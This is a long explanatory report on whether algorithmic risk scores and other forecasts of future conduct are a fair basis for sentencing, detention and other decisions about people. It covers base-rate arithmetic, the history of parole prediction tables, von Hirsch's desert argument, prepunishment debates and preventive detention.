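# Should AI decision systems treat people by predicted future conduct rather than past acts?

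## Past acts and forecasts as grounds for treating a person

AI decision systems are programs that score or sort people from data, and their output decides, or helps an official decide, what happens to those people. Courts, police forces, public agencies and companies use them to choose whom to detain, stop, investigate, ban or refuse. Many of these systems forecast what a person will do, and somebody acts on the forecast before the person has done it. The question of whether a forecast is a fair ground for treating one person worse than another is much older than the software. Lawyers, criminologists and philosophers argued over it through the 1970s and 1980s, mostly about prison sentences, and most of the debate's vocabulary comes from them.

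Suppose Allen and Baker rob a shop together. Both carry knives and threaten the clerk, they split the money evenly, and neither has a criminal record. After a court convicts them, a program rates Allen as a high risk for further violence and Baker as a low risk, largely because Allen left school early and has no job, while Baker has worked for the same employer for ten years. The two men should get the same sentence if it depends on their past acts, but Allen should get a longer one, perhaps much longer, if it depends on the forecast.

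The case for equal sentences rests on desert, meaning what people merit for what they have done, judged by the harm they caused and how much they are to blame. Retributivists, who build their theory of punishment on this idea, think punishment is fitting in itself because the offender deserves it, and not as a means to another end, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*. The case for unequal sentences rests on incapacitation, which means physically preventing a person from committing crimes, usually by imprisonment. Incapacitation does not need to deter or reform anyone. A sentence with this aim should last as long as the offender remains a threat, so its proper length depends on what the offender would do if released.

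Whether a difference in sentences is unfair depends on the aim of sentencing. *Principles for choice of sentence*, an article on Swedish law, describes two people who commit the same crime, but the one with higher social status gets a lighter sentence. Under desert, this is unfair because social class has no bearing on how serious the crime was. Under incapacitation, the difference might be justifiable, since jobs, income and schooling correlate somewhat with reoffending.

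The state can also confine people because of a forecast, without claiming to punish them. This is preventive detention, which Dissent's *Preventive Detention* describes as "locking people up for what they might do". *Predictions of Dangerousness* (Miller and Morris, 1987) recounts that for many years in England, a habitual criminal who had finished his term stayed in custody but had more comforts and recreation, because the state was now only detaining him. English judges did not always accept a bare forecast. *Preventive Confinement* (Dershowitz, 1973) cites a 1952 appeal ruling that a court demanding sureties of the peace (a guarantee of good behaviour) needed proof of "something actually done".

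### Scores and thresholds

A risk score is a number or category that gives how likely a person is to do a specified thing within a specified time. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) give an example in which "high risk" might mean a 45% chance of arrest for a new crime within a year. They add that this figure doesn't show whether the danger comes from the person's character or situation. A starving man left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of theft because of his situation, and the sensible response is to feed him.

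A scale that California's prison department built in the 1960s shows how simple a prediction tool can be. *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment* (Greenberg, 1975) lists its twelve items, which added up to a maximum of 76 points. High scores meant good prospects. A prisoner earned 12 points for five straight years without an arrest, 9 for no history of opiate use, and 6 for a family without a criminal record. Six months or more with one employer earned another 5, which Baker would get and Allen might not.

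The outcome a tool predicts needs careful checking, because tools are trained on official records of arrests, convictions and returns to prison, which are not the same as crimes. Greenberg studied 25,602 men paroled from American prisons in 1970. Nearly 19% returned to prison within a year, but half of those who returned were not suspected of a new offence and had instead broken a parole rule, such as a ban on drinking or keeping bad company. A tool that predicts "return to prison" from data like these is partly predicting what parole officers will do.

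To use a score to make decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, which older writers call the cutting line. The system treats people who score above it as dangerous, or those who score below it on a scale like California's, where high scores were good. Wherever the threshold is set, the system will make two kinds of mistake: false positives, people it flags as future offenders who would not have offended, and false negatives, people it does not flag who go on to offend.

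### Why most of the people flagged can be harmless

If 500 people in a group of 10,000 will commit a violent crime, the base rate, meaning the share of the group who will do the predicted thing, is 5%. In this example, a tool flags 70% of the 500 and clears 80% of the other 9,500.

| | Will commit a violent crime | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 1,900 | 2,250 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 7,600 | 7,750 |
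| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people, yet 84% of the people it flags are harmless (1,900 of 2,250). The percentages differ because the first divides those 1,900 people by everyone who is harmless, and the second divides them by everyone flagged. Where the predicted act is rare, there are so many harmless people that a modest share of them far outnumbers the real offenders. Even if a better tool cleared 95% of the harmless people and still caught 350 offenders, it would wrongly flag 475 people, and 58% of those flagged would be harmless.

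In symbols, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of future offenders the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless people it flags. The share of flagged people who are harmless is then

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *s b*].

Suppose 5% of a group will offend, and a tool flags 70% of those who will and 20% of those who won't. Then 84% of the people it flags won't offend. If half the group will offend, the same tool is wrong about only 22% of the people it flags. So a tool that works tolerably in a group where half will offend can be wrong about most of the people it flags in a group where few will.

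The score is still informative. In the table, about 16% of the flagged people go on to commit a violent crime, against 2% of the rest. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the tool is worth using. The tool classifies 79.5% of the 10,000 people correctly, while a rule of never flagging anyone would be right for 95% but miss everyone who goes on to commit a violent crime. Which is better depends on how many times worse one kind of error is than the other (the cost ratio), and arithmetic can't determine that ratio.

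Real tools also face a trade-off that the example left out. A threshold that clears more harmless people usually misses more offenders. The psychologist Albert Rosen showed this in 1954 for suicide among mental patients, and von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, applied the result to crime. Rosen imagined 12,000 patients, 40 of whom would kill themselves. A test that was right about 75% of each group would find 30 of the 40 and wrongly flag 2,990 others. A stricter threshold would find 24 and wrongly flag 1,196. A threshold strict enough to clear 99.5% of the patients who were not suicidal would find one and wrongly flag 60. Rosen assumed these detection rates rather than measuring them, but the pattern requires only a rare event and an imperfect test.

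### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

The literature uses the term "false positive rate" for both of the percentages above. *Recent Trends in American Criminal Sentencing Theory* (von Hirsch, 1983) reports a "false positives rate" of 60% for a statistical forecast of violence, meaning that 60% of the people predicted to be violent were not found to be. Statisticians today use the term for the share of harmless people whom a test flags. In the worked example, the older usage gives 84% and the modern one 20%, so a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the tool.

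Greenberg took 5,910 men whom California paroled in 1967 and asked what would have happened if the parole board had kept those with the worst scores in prison. Holding only the men in the lowest band of scores would have detained 3% of those who did not come back with a new felony sentence within two years. Holding everyone outside the best bands would have detained 72% of them. Although that share depended on the cutoff, 87% of the men held at any cutoff would have been harmless by the same measure. The scale did little better than chance, since only 12% of all the parolees came back with a new felony sentence and random selection would therefore have given 88%.

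From here on, *false-positive rate* has its modern meaning, the share of harmless people whom a system flags. This report calls the share of flagged people who are harmless the *false discovery rate*, even where earlier authors called it the false-positive rate.

### Forecasting crime before 1982

Laws that act on expected wrongdoing go back at least to the sixteenth century. Miller and Morris first list the English vagrancy acts, which let the authorities move against "sturdy rogues" and people loitering with intent, followed by habitual-offender laws and the sexual-psychopath statutes of the twentieth century. Statistical methods came later. In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates on items that seemed to go with success and calculating the failure rate for each score. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, compares the method to a life insurer's mortality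 table.

Illinois put the idea into practice after a scandal. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police searching his office found letters showing that officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission that included the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied the records of 3,000 parolees. He compared the men on 21 factors and gave each man a point for every factor on which his group had violated parole less often than average. The table he published in 1928 showed that 1.5% of the men in the highest-scoring band had violated parole, compared with 76% in the lowest. Illinois prisons adopted the method within a few years.

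Only 25 of the table's 1,000 men are in the worst band, so the wide spread in failure rates rests partly on a small group. The largest group, 287 men, is in a middle band where 44% failed, so for them the score was close to a coin toss. Schuessler cites a review of 22 published tables which found that, on average, they cut prediction errors by 16% compared with guessing the most common outcome for everyone. Tables also became less accurate over time. When a researcher tried the 1938 Illinois table on men paroled in 1939 and 1940, it predicted markedly more failures than occurred.

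Stevenson and Cox trace these tools to eugenic criminology, which held that crime comes mostly from an inferior class of people who are defective from birth, and that the state should identify them and shut them away. That description fits Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck well. The Harvard couple, who built rival tables, wanted tribunals with power to confine the incorrigible for life. The evidence about Burgess is more indirect. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his items included nationality, "mental age" and social types such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well", but most of his research was about neighbourhoods and social conditions. Stevenson and Cox say that a bad origin does not automatically make present use wrong.

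Few states copied the tables, but nearly everyone accepted the principle behind them. Von Hirsch describes a consensus, lasting into the 1960s, that the crime determined guilt while the sentence should depend on the offender's prospects of reform and risk of relapse. Someone with a good prognosis could get a mild sentence for a serious crime, while someone with a bad one could spend years in prison for a lesser crime. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for state legislatures, let a judge hold a felon well beyond the ordinary maximum if the judge found him "a dangerous, mentally abnormal person" from whom the public needed protection. Maryland went further and allowed indefinite confinement, possibly for life, after a first conviction for a wide range of offences, some of them rather minor.

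The consensus broke up in the 1970s, only partly because of forecasting. Reviews of treatment programmes found that treated offenders generally went back to crime as often as untreated ones. When researchers gave fifty federal judges the same case files, one judge gave three years for a crime that another punished with twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Researchers also began counting false positives. Ernst Wenk and James Robison followed more than 4,000 young offenders in California for fifteen months after release, and about one in forty committed a new violent offence in that time. A history of violence was among the best warning signs they found, but Greenberg calculated that detaining everyone who had one would have meant holding 19 apparently non-violent youths for each violent one, and would have missed half of the violent ones. Homicide was even harder to predict. Of the 25,602 men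 paroled in 1970, 40 were back in prison within a year for a new killing, and only 3 of them had been serving time for a killing before.

Greenberg's article also gave the debate its main distinction, between selective and collective incapacitation. He defined selective incapacitation as confining people because they, and not others, are predicted to offend if free. Collective incapacitation is the prevention of crime by holding people in prison, whatever the reason they are held. A collective sentencing policy gives the same term to everyone convicted of a given offence. Allen and Baker might each serve five years, on the assumption that some robbers would rob again, with no attempt to predict which ones. A selective policy might give Allen eight years and Baker two. Greenberg thought the forecasts of his day were far too poor for that, but the idea returned in 1982 in a proposal from the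 RAND Corporation, a research institute. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson regarded the proposal as predictive sentencing under a new name.

Stevenson and Cox find that many American states now use statistical forecasts at many stages of a criminal case. At a bail hearing, a judge may consult a defendant's score before deciding whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At sentencing, a score can influence whether a convicted person goes to prison and for how long. At a parole hearing, officials use a score to help decide whether to release a prisoner early, which is the purpose Burgess designed his table for.

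## The argument from desert and the replies to it

The argument from desert, unlike most objections to forecasts, would apply even to a forecast that was never wrong. Its best-known defender, the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, holds that Allen's longer sentence would be unjust even if the program were right about him. The argument appears in von Hirsch and Gottfredson's *Selective Incapacitation*, from a 1983–84 law review issue on the subject, and in von Hirsch's later essay *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*. Don Gottfredson had himself devised a prediction scale for California's prisons. The argument has four steps.

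1. Punishment condemns. A fine and a tax both take money, but only the fine implies that the person paying it did something wrong.
2. A harsher punishment condemns more strongly. If robbers get longer terms than burglars, the courts are treating robbery as the worse crime.
3. People can deserve condemnation only for wrongful choices they have already made.
4. The severity of a punishment should therefore depend on how wrong those choices were, and a forecast of later choices cannot justly add to it.

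If a court gives Allen eight years and Baker two for a robbery in which they did the same things, it treats Allen as far more to blame. A more accurate program would not fix this, because it would make the court surer of what Allen will do after his release, while the court is condemning him for the robbery.

Von Hirsch thinks a state should condemn offenders and not simply restrain people who are dangerous, because condemnation acknowledges that the victim had rights and that the offender violated them. A state that only restrained people would be handling them like dangerous animals, whereas condemnation treats the offender as someone who can think about right and wrong, and who may feel remorse, try to stop, or argue that the act wasn't wrong.

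Condemnation alone does not explain prisons, since a judge could condemn a robber in words. Von Hirsch therefore adds prevention as a reason for them. People are fallible, and the prospect of prison gives them a further reason to obey the law when the moral reason isn't enough. If punishment prevented no crime, he thinks, the state should stop inflicting it and find another way to express blame. A critic may ask why prevention can justify having prisons but not the length of Allen's term. On von Hirsch's account, the law makes the same threat to everybody, on the assumption that everybody can respond to moral reasons, whereas a judge who gave Allen extra years to prevent crime would be assuming that he, in particular, won't.

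Nobody can say, though, whether an armed robber deserves two years or three. Von Hirsch concedes this and replies that desert is better for comparing sentences than for setting their length. A legislature can set the whole scale of penalties high or low, and he favours low, because very harsh penalties turn punishment from a moral appeal into a mere threat. Within that scale, people who did equal wrong should get equal sentences, and worse crimes should get longer ones. He would compare crimes as different as burglary and assault by asking how much each typically damages a victim's quality of life and how culpable the offender was.

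### A predictor that is never wrong

Philosophers have imagined someone who knows the future to test the claim that people must not be blamed for a choice before they make it. Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells a 1992 story by Christopher New in which a driver, Algy, is going to speed at 10:31 tomorrow. Algy offers to pay the fine if a policeman, Ben, issues the ticket today, and says he will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes the ticket with tomorrow's date and cashes the cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as predicted. New called this "prepunishment" and suggested that Ben may have done nothing wrong. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), New holds that the only real obstacle to punishing people before their crimes is that we usually can't know enough about what they will do.

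Saul Smilansky objected in 1994 that Algy can still decide not to speed, so Ben fails to respect him by punishing him while he has the chance to stay innocent. New answered that if Ben knows Algy won't take the chance, waiting is an empty gesture. Kaiserman, in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, sides with New. He imagines that Algy has a time machine and could go back and burn his car before his past offences, though he never will. The police may surely punish him for those offences anyway, so punishment can't be wrong merely because someone could still prevent the offence. Kaiserman also doubts that desert always depends on past acts. People might honour a soldier who has volunteered for a suicide mission before the mission starts. If the soldier backs out at the last minute, many would feel that he never deserved the honour, which suggests that his desert depended on what he was going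 to do.

Even if New and Kaiserman are right, their conclusion does not support giving Allen eight years. Ben punishes Algy for speeding that Algy does go on to commit, and Ben makes no attempt to prevent it. The extra years for Allen are meant to prevent his next robbery, and if they succeed, there is no robbery for them to punish. Kaiserman makes the same distinction and says that preventive detention is not punishment at all, though it may sometimes be justified. So von Hirsch's argument survives a perfect predictor wherever the confinement works, because Allen would never have made the choice that the judge knew he would have made if free.

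Could Allen deserve blame for what he would have done? Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, argues that courts already punish some people on this basis. In Greene's example, John's friends tell the police that he plans to murder his ex-wife. Detectives follow him and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches her house with a gun. The Model Penal Code requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards the killing, such as lying in wait. One can read the intention and the step as the crime itself, or as evidence that John would have attacked her if nobody had stopped him. The second reading would explain why the Code excuses a person who freely gives up the plan, and Greene thinks it fits at least some convictions.

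Attempt law is still very different from a risk score. On either reading, John picked up a gun and drove to the house, whereas Allen's score is high because he left school early and has no job.

A court would need a much stronger doctrine to show that Allen deserved the extra years, and Statman (1997) describes one in *The Time to Punish and the Problem of Moral Luck*. On his reading, the case for prepunishment assumes that luck should make no difference to blame, so a person who hasn't yet had the opportunity to offend can be as guilty as one who has. Statman points out that this assumption has further implications that New did not accept. Bad character would be enough for guilt, and the state could punish people before they had formed any intention to do wrong.

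Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, defends the ordinary view that prepunishment is wrong, deriving it from the theory that punishment is a way of communicating with offenders about their wrongs. Kaiserman offers a counterexample in which a habitual speeder sees nothing wrong with speeding until the police arrest him for a future offence and make him meet the victims of road accidents. He now sincerely regrets the speeding he knows he will do some day when he is late, so the punishment has communicated its message before the offence. The example is coherent, but it depends on the man knowing that he will give in, and most people facing a forecast would reasonably say that they intend to prove it wrong.

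Greene (2021), in *The consequentialist problem with prepunishment*, argues that even consequentialists, who judge acts and policies by their results, have reason to object to prepunishment, because the threat of it does not deter in the usual way. A man with his finger on the trigger can reason that if the police were going to punish him in advance, they would have done so already. Kaiserman works out how much deterrence is left. Suppose that of every 100 murderers the police can punish 60 afterwards and another 10 only beforehand, while 30 escape altogether. Prepunishment then raises the chance of punishment from 60% to 70% for someone who is still far from the crime. A man about to shoot knows he isn't one of the 10, so his chance is 60 out of 90, or 67%. But the police could produce the same 67% just by sending the 10 a letter saying that they will kill and get away with it. Locking them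 up adds deterrence only for people at an earlier stage, who are deciding what company to keep or how to bring up a child.

### Three models of sentencing

Few real systems follow desert or prediction alone. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson distinguish three models by how much influence each allows a forecast. The table's last column gives made-up terms for Allen and Baker.

| Model | What mainly sets the sentence | What a forecast may change | Allen and Baker |
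|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | How serious the crime was | Nothing that makes one sentence more severe than another for an equal crime | 5 years each |
| Modified desert | How serious the crime was | The term, by a modest amount | 5½ and 4½ years |
| Neopositivist | Risk and other crime-control aims | The term, within extreme limits | 8 and 2 years |

Under the desert model, a court may still choose between two community penalties of roughly equal severity because one offers better treatment. The psychologist John Monahan proposed a version of modified desert in 1982. The neopositivist model revives the older consensus that the sentence should depend on the offender's prospects, and von Hirsch and Gottfredson attribute a version of it to a 1979 American Bar Association task force. Only the neopositivist model would allow the most ambitious option in Peter Greenwood's 1982 RAND proposal, under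 which predicted high-rate robbers might serve five or more times as long as other robbers.

Adjusting sentences slightly on the basis of forecasts does little injustice, but it probably prevents little crime, because crime rates respond weakly to small changes in punishment. Larger adjustments might prevent more crime, but they treat offenders who deserve the same punishment more unequally. Von Hirsch adds that sentencing purely by desert already keeps serious offenders in prison for a time and may deter others. A predictive scheme should therefore be credited only with the additional crimes it prevents.

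Greenwood replied in *Responses*, which he and Norval Morris published in the same law review issue. He described his plan as a supplement to desert. A state would first set minimum and maximum terms by desert and work out how many cells those terms required. It could then use any spare cells to hold high-risk offenders longer, within those limits. This proposal is more modest than the one he put to a Senate subcommittee in 1981. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson quote him telling the senators that only incapacitation gave reasonable grounds for deciding how severely to sentence one offender relative to another.

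A committed consequentialist would want predictions to decide more than who fills spare prison cells. Pershan, writing in the same journal, imagines a judge who knows that one convict will commit a hundred more offences in the next ten years unless she goes to prison, and that another will never endanger anybody again. If their crimes were equal, a strict desert theorist has to say it would be wrong to imprison the first and put the second on probation, even if the result is a hundred victims. The consequentialist view also has an awkward implication. If the judge knew just as surely that someone with no convictions would commit a hundred offences, the same reasoning would send that person to prison, and it would no longer matter whether someone had been convicted.

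Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had worked on criminal justice policy for Senator Edward Kennedy, thought the desert theorists were selective in their objections. In *Selective Incapacitation and the Effort to Improve the Fairness of Existing Sentencing Practices*, he notes that every prison term already serves social aims such as deterrence, and asks why prediction should offend anyone's sense of justice. But a court can pursue deterrence by raising the penalty for all robbers alike. Von Hirsch objects to prediction because it gives different sentences to robbers who did the same thing.

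### Criminal records

Feinberg also argued that a person with a long criminal record deserves more punishment regardless of future risk. High-risk offenders tend to have long records, so if he is right, a judge who relies on the record satisfies both principles at once, which would resolve much of the dispute. The US Federal Sentencing Guidelines contain the same idea. *Desert and the Eighth Amendment* (2008) quotes them as calling a defendant with a record "more culpable" than a first offender, and remarks that people make this assumption casually.

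Von Hirsch and Gottfredson reply that desert and prediction weigh a criminal record differently. Age at first conviction is the clearest example. Greenwood's scale gave a point for a conviction before the age of sixteen, because people who start early tend to keep offending. A man with one minor conviction at fifteen would therefore score worse on that item than a man who started at twenty and committed more crimes, and graver ones. A ranking by blame should reverse that order, since we usually blame children less. The scale also gave a robber a point for an earlier robbery conviction but not for an earlier conviction for a worse crime. Two more items counted time in custody, which depends partly on how severe earlier judges were.

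Prediction and desert differ further over arrests. Feinberg wanted to count arrests for violent crime, including juvenile arrests, because convictions capture only a fraction of the crimes people commit. He admitted "a certain injustice" in this and pointed out that police and prosecutors use arrests all the time. He may well have been right about prediction, but an arrest without a conviction does not establish that the person did anything, so a court has nothing to condemn. By asking for arrests to be counted, Feinberg gave up the overlap with desert that he had relied on.

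Desert theorists disagree about how much a record should count, even when it consists only of convictions. Von Hirsch would give first offenders a limited discount, out of sympathy for a lapse by someone who had shown self-control until then. The discount would shrink with each new conviction until it disappeared, so having ten convictions would count no more against an offender than having five. A risk score has no such limit. Von Hirsch (1984), in *Ethics of Selective Incapacitation*, concludes that desert and prediction differ both in how much weight they give a record and in which parts of it may count.

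Convictions also have some of the same defects as arrests. In Minnesota, Black and Native American people make up a larger share of those arrested and those convicted of felonies than of the state's population (Mitchell 2023). Mitchell writes that the arrests lay the groundwork for the criminal history score that judges there use in sentencing. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its members will build up longer records without having made worse choices. That is as much a problem for desert theorists who count prior records as it is for forecasters.

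### Desert as an outer limit

The law professor Norval Morris offered the best-known compromise, *limiting retributivism*. In his view, desert only rules out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient, and within the remaining range a judge may consider other factors, including the risk of reoffending. If robbery deserves between three and seven years, Baker could get three and Allen seven. Frase (2003), in *Limiting Retributivism*, calls this the consensus model of punishment and finds some version of it in almost every American state. Slobogin (2021) proposes a system in which desert sets the range and expert parole boards use risk assessment tools to decide how long each person stays in prison.

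Von Hirsch objects that the range lets Allen serve more than twice as long as Baker for the same crime. Even if we don't know how many years a robbery deserves, we know that two equal robberies deserve the same sentence. Morris's defenders can answer that neither man gets more than he deserves, so Allen's only complaint is that Baker got less. The disagreement comes down to whether that complaint has any force. Von Hirsch thinks it has a great deal, because Allen's longer sentence publicly marks him as the worse offender.

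Other critics accept more of Morris's framework. Lewis grants that limiting retributivism is the best theory, that risk tools are reliable for every individual, and that courts will use them only to shorten sentences, but still argues that risk-based sentencing is unjust. Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, suspects that the compromise will differ little from desert in practice. The American Law Institute's draft let judges depart from desert only where the departure would achieve its purpose, and the evidence that it would is often thin.

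An outer limit must also restrain punishment in practice. McLeod (2024), in *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, reports that scholars describe the rule against undeserved punishment as a consensus norm in American law, although many American sentences seem to far exceed what the offender deserves. Some critics conclude that desert is too vague to restrain anyone. If they are right, using forecasts "within the limits of desert" gives Allen little protection where the legal maximum for robbery is very high.

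Morris himself was wary of selective incapacitation. He wanted judges to know the reoffending rates for the kind of person they were sentencing, and he thought the research behind the RAND proposal was valuable. But he predicted that politicians would use the proposal's language to justify the longer sentences they already wanted and ignore the shorter ones that were supposed to balance them.

### Confinement without blame

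The desert argument assumes that every added year of prison adds condemnation. A state might try to avoid the argument by giving Allen two years as punishment and six as something other than punishment. England once sentenced habitual criminals this way, and Morris judges that such two-part systems did not work particularly well.

Paul Robinson nevertheless argued in *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001) for openly separating punishment from preventive detention. American legislatures, he wrote, had been hiding preventive detention inside criminal sentences, for example by requiring very long terms for repeat offenders. Under his proposal, a court would sentence Allen to what the robbery deserves. If the state still thought Allen dangerous at the end of the term, it would have to make a separate case for holding him, review that case regularly, and keep him in non-punitive conditions. This meets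 von Hirsch's argument on its own terms, provided the detention really does differ from prison, since another six years in the same cell would carry the same blame whatever the state called it.

The remaining objection is from liberty. In *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999), the legal scholar Stephen Morse describes two main grounds on which American law allows long confinement: a person deserves punishment, or is dangerous and not responsible for his or her conduct because of a mental disorder. Once Allen has served his sentence, neither ground applies to him. He is a responsible adult who can still choose to obey the law, and Morse thinks the state should normally leave such people free and accept the danger. Slobogin disagrees in *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003). He would permit the preventive detention of people whom even the prospect of serious punishment does not deter, because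 leaving them free and punishing them later would not influence their choices. That would cover some determined or very impulsive offenders, but not automatically everyone with a high score, since a score gives the chance of an offence and does not show whether a threat would prevent it.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso hold that nobody has the kind of free will that could make blame or punishment deserved, because people's actions result from causes beyond their control. They argue that the state may still confine dangerous people, for the same reason that it may quarantine the carrier of a deadly disease. The carrier has done nothing wrong, so the quarantine should be no longer or harsher than safety requires, and the state owes the carrier care. On this model, Allen would live in decent conditions, receive help, and go home when he was no longer a threat. Caruso adds that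 the state should deal with poverty and other causes of crime, much as health officials clean up a contaminated water supply.

Doctors can quarantine carriers before they infect anyone, however, so the quarantine model seems to permit confining dangerous people who have committed no crime. Its defenders reply that forecasts are unreliable and that liberty weighs heavily against confinement. The first reply would weaken as forecasts improved, leaving only the appeal to liberty. Smilansky, New's critic, raises a different problem. If prisoners deserve no hardship, justice would require the state to make their confinement almost as pleasant as freedom, which would be extremely expensive and would deter nobody.

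### Prison space in Minnesota

Greenwood and Feinberg also defended prediction on practical grounds, saying that selective incapacitation could relieve crowded prisons by reserving cells for the most dangerous offenders. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson replied by citing Minnesota, whose sentencing commission had compared the two approaches when it wrote guidelines for the state's judges.

Minnesota's sentencing commission drew a grid, with the seriousness of the current crime on one axis and the length of the criminal record on the other, and drew a line across it to separate prison from lesser penalties. If the line was fairly flat, prison would depend mostly on the crime; if it was steep, prison would depend mostly on the record, which the commission treated as a rough sign of risk. The commission chose what it called a "modified" desert line, which was close to the flat one. Minnesota would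 imprison more of the people who had committed serious crimes such as robbery, and few burglars except those with long records. A steep line would have kept some robbers out of prison and imprisoned more repeat burglars. In theory, either approach would have filled about the same number of cells.

The comparison shows a gap in Greenwood's calculation. He compared imprisoning all convicted robbers with imprisoning only the high-risk ones, which naturally needed fewer cells. But a state that sentences by risk would also have to consider high-risk burglars and thieves, who would take up much of the space left by the low-risk robbers. Greenwood did make a fair point about grids like Minnesota's when he called their record columns a "back door risk prediction scale", because the state had reduced the role of prediction but not removed it.

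Minnesota's later experience supports the claim that a state can control its prison numbers without relying mainly on forecasts. In *Sentencing guidelines in Minnesota, 1978-2003*, Frase finds that the state matched its sentences to the space available, avoided overcrowding and used custody sparingly, even as appeal rulings, new laws and sentencing practice undercut the commission's emphasis on desert. The most likely explanation for this control is that the commission measured prison capacity before it set the sentences, which a state that favoured prediction could also have done. This fits Morris's view that no theory of punishment has much effect on overcrowding.

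### Decisions that do not condemn

Von Hirsch's argument starts from the fact that punishment condemns, so it does not apply to treatment that carries no blame. A bank that refuses Allen a loan because he will probably not repay it is protecting its money without accusing him of anything. Contract law also acts on forecasts. Kaiserman notes that in many countries a buyer can sue for damages before the delivery date, as soon as it is clear that the seller will not deliver. Kaiserman offers this in support of prepunishment, but it is a better example of acting early without blame, because the damages compensate the buyer without condemning the seller.

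An offer of help is even less like punishment. If a public agency offers Allen job training because a program rates him as high risk, he gains something and can turn it down. Baker might complain that nobody offered him a place, but that complaint is about how the agency distributes its help, not about blame.

Closing someone's account may or may not condemn them. A bank that drops a customer because the account costs too much to run makes no accusation. But if it drops the customer because a program predicts fraud, and then passes a fraud warning to other banks, it casts doubt on the customer's honesty based on acts that may never happen. This effectively condemns the customer, so von Hirsch's objection applies even though no court is involved. The same is true of a platform that bans a user "for abuse" based only on a forecast.

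Treatment can also seriously harm people without condemning them. A family that every lender turns down may lose far more than a shoplifter who pays a fine. The family has no complaint based on desert, so it would have to object on other grounds, such as the chance that the forecast is wrong or the family's need for housing.

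## The argument about people wrongly flagged and the replies to it

Someone who accepts that the state may confine people purely to prevent crime can still object that a forecast was wrong. Suppose a court gives Allen six extra years because of his score, but he would have lived peacefully if released, so the extra years protect nobody. As von Hirsch and Gottfredson describe it, such a man loses his liberty because some people like him commit further crimes and nobody knows enough to tell him apart from them. He can't prove the forecast wrong either, because while he is confined he can't show how he would have behaved outside.

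Unlike the argument from desert, this objection would disappear if forecasts became perfect. Until then, von Hirsch and Gottfredson say, its force depends on how often the forecast is wrong and how much the sentence depends on it. In the earlier example, 1,900 of the 2,250 people flagged were harmless. If every flag adds six years in prison, harmless people will serve 11,400 of the 13,500 extra years. If it adds six months, they will serve 950 extra years, even though the tool makes the same mistakes.

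In the early 1980s the error rates were high, and researchers disagreed about whether they were falling. John Monahan reviewed six studies of forecasts of violence. In most of them, more than 60% of the people forecast to be violent were wrongly flagged. He thought forecasters might do better over short periods and with people who had long histories of violence. Moore, Estrich and colleagues wrote in *Dealing with Dangerous Offenders* (1983) that the errors in sorting high-rate from low-rate offenders had already become much smaller. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson saw no such progress in Greenwood's scale, because more than half of the robbers it classed as high-rate had low or medium rates.

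Even an enormous error rate may not matter when a flag burdens people very little. Miller and Morris give the example of President Reagan's 1983 speech to the National Rifle Association, where everyone in the audience had to walk through a metal detector. They guess that the chance of an assassination attempt was one in a hundred million. Almost everyone the guards checked was harmless, but the check was reasonable because it took only a moment and the feared harm was grave. Miller and Morris would also let the guards turn away anyone who had previously threatened the President, but they would require a much higher probability before the state imprisoned anyone.

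### Judges already predict

Greenwood conceded in his 1982 report that his scheme would misclassify some offenders and hold them longer than they deserved. He replied that critics should compare it with the existing system, not with perfect prediction, which nobody will ever have. Judges already guess who is dangerous, so if a scale is more accurate, fewer harmless people will suffer. Miller and Morris go further and call it unethical to keep relying on intuition if statistical prediction produces fewer errors. They also expect published rules to leave less room for racial prejudice than private hunches, although they admit that some commonly used factors, such as a poor job record, count against minorities more often. Slobogin (2024), in *Preventive Justice*, makes a similar case for today's algorithms, which he thinks could reduce the number of people of every ethnicity in jail and prison.

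The Texas case of Thomas Barefoot shows how bad expert judgement can be as an alternative to statistical prediction. Barefoot had killed a police officer but had no earlier conviction for a violent offence. Under Texas law, the jury could choose a death sentence if it found that he would probably commit more violence. One psychiatrist told the jury that the chance of this was "one hundred percent and absolute", and another, who had never examined him, testified that he would be violent. The best research of the time suggested that psychiatrists were right in about one in three such predictions. The Supreme Court allowed the testimony in 1983, and Texas executed Barefoot the next year. A table of reoffending rates would at least have given the jury a figure well short of certainty.

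Von Hirsch and Gottfredson answer that Greenwood left out a third option besides a judge's hunch and a statistical scale. Courts can give forecasts a small role or none, as the guidelines in Minnesota and Washington did. So the comparative reply is strongest where an official can hardly avoid a forecast. At a bail hearing, for example, nobody has yet proved a crime, and the judge has to form some view of what the defendant will do before trial. Moore and colleagues thought that crowding made forecasts nearly inevitable in prisons too, since officials who lack cells will keep the people they consider most dangerous. But those officials could instead choose whom to keep by the seriousness of the crime.

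A more accurate forecast can also do more harm than a less accurate one if courts give it more weight. Suppose judges add six months to the sentences of 100 robbers they think dangerous, and they are wrong about 70 of them. Those 70 harmless men serve 35 extra years in total. If a scale is wrong about only 50 of the 100, but judges trust it enough to add five years, those 50 serve 250 extra years. This applies to Greenwood's plan, because the large cuts in crime he projected came from the options in which a robber's score most affected his sentence.

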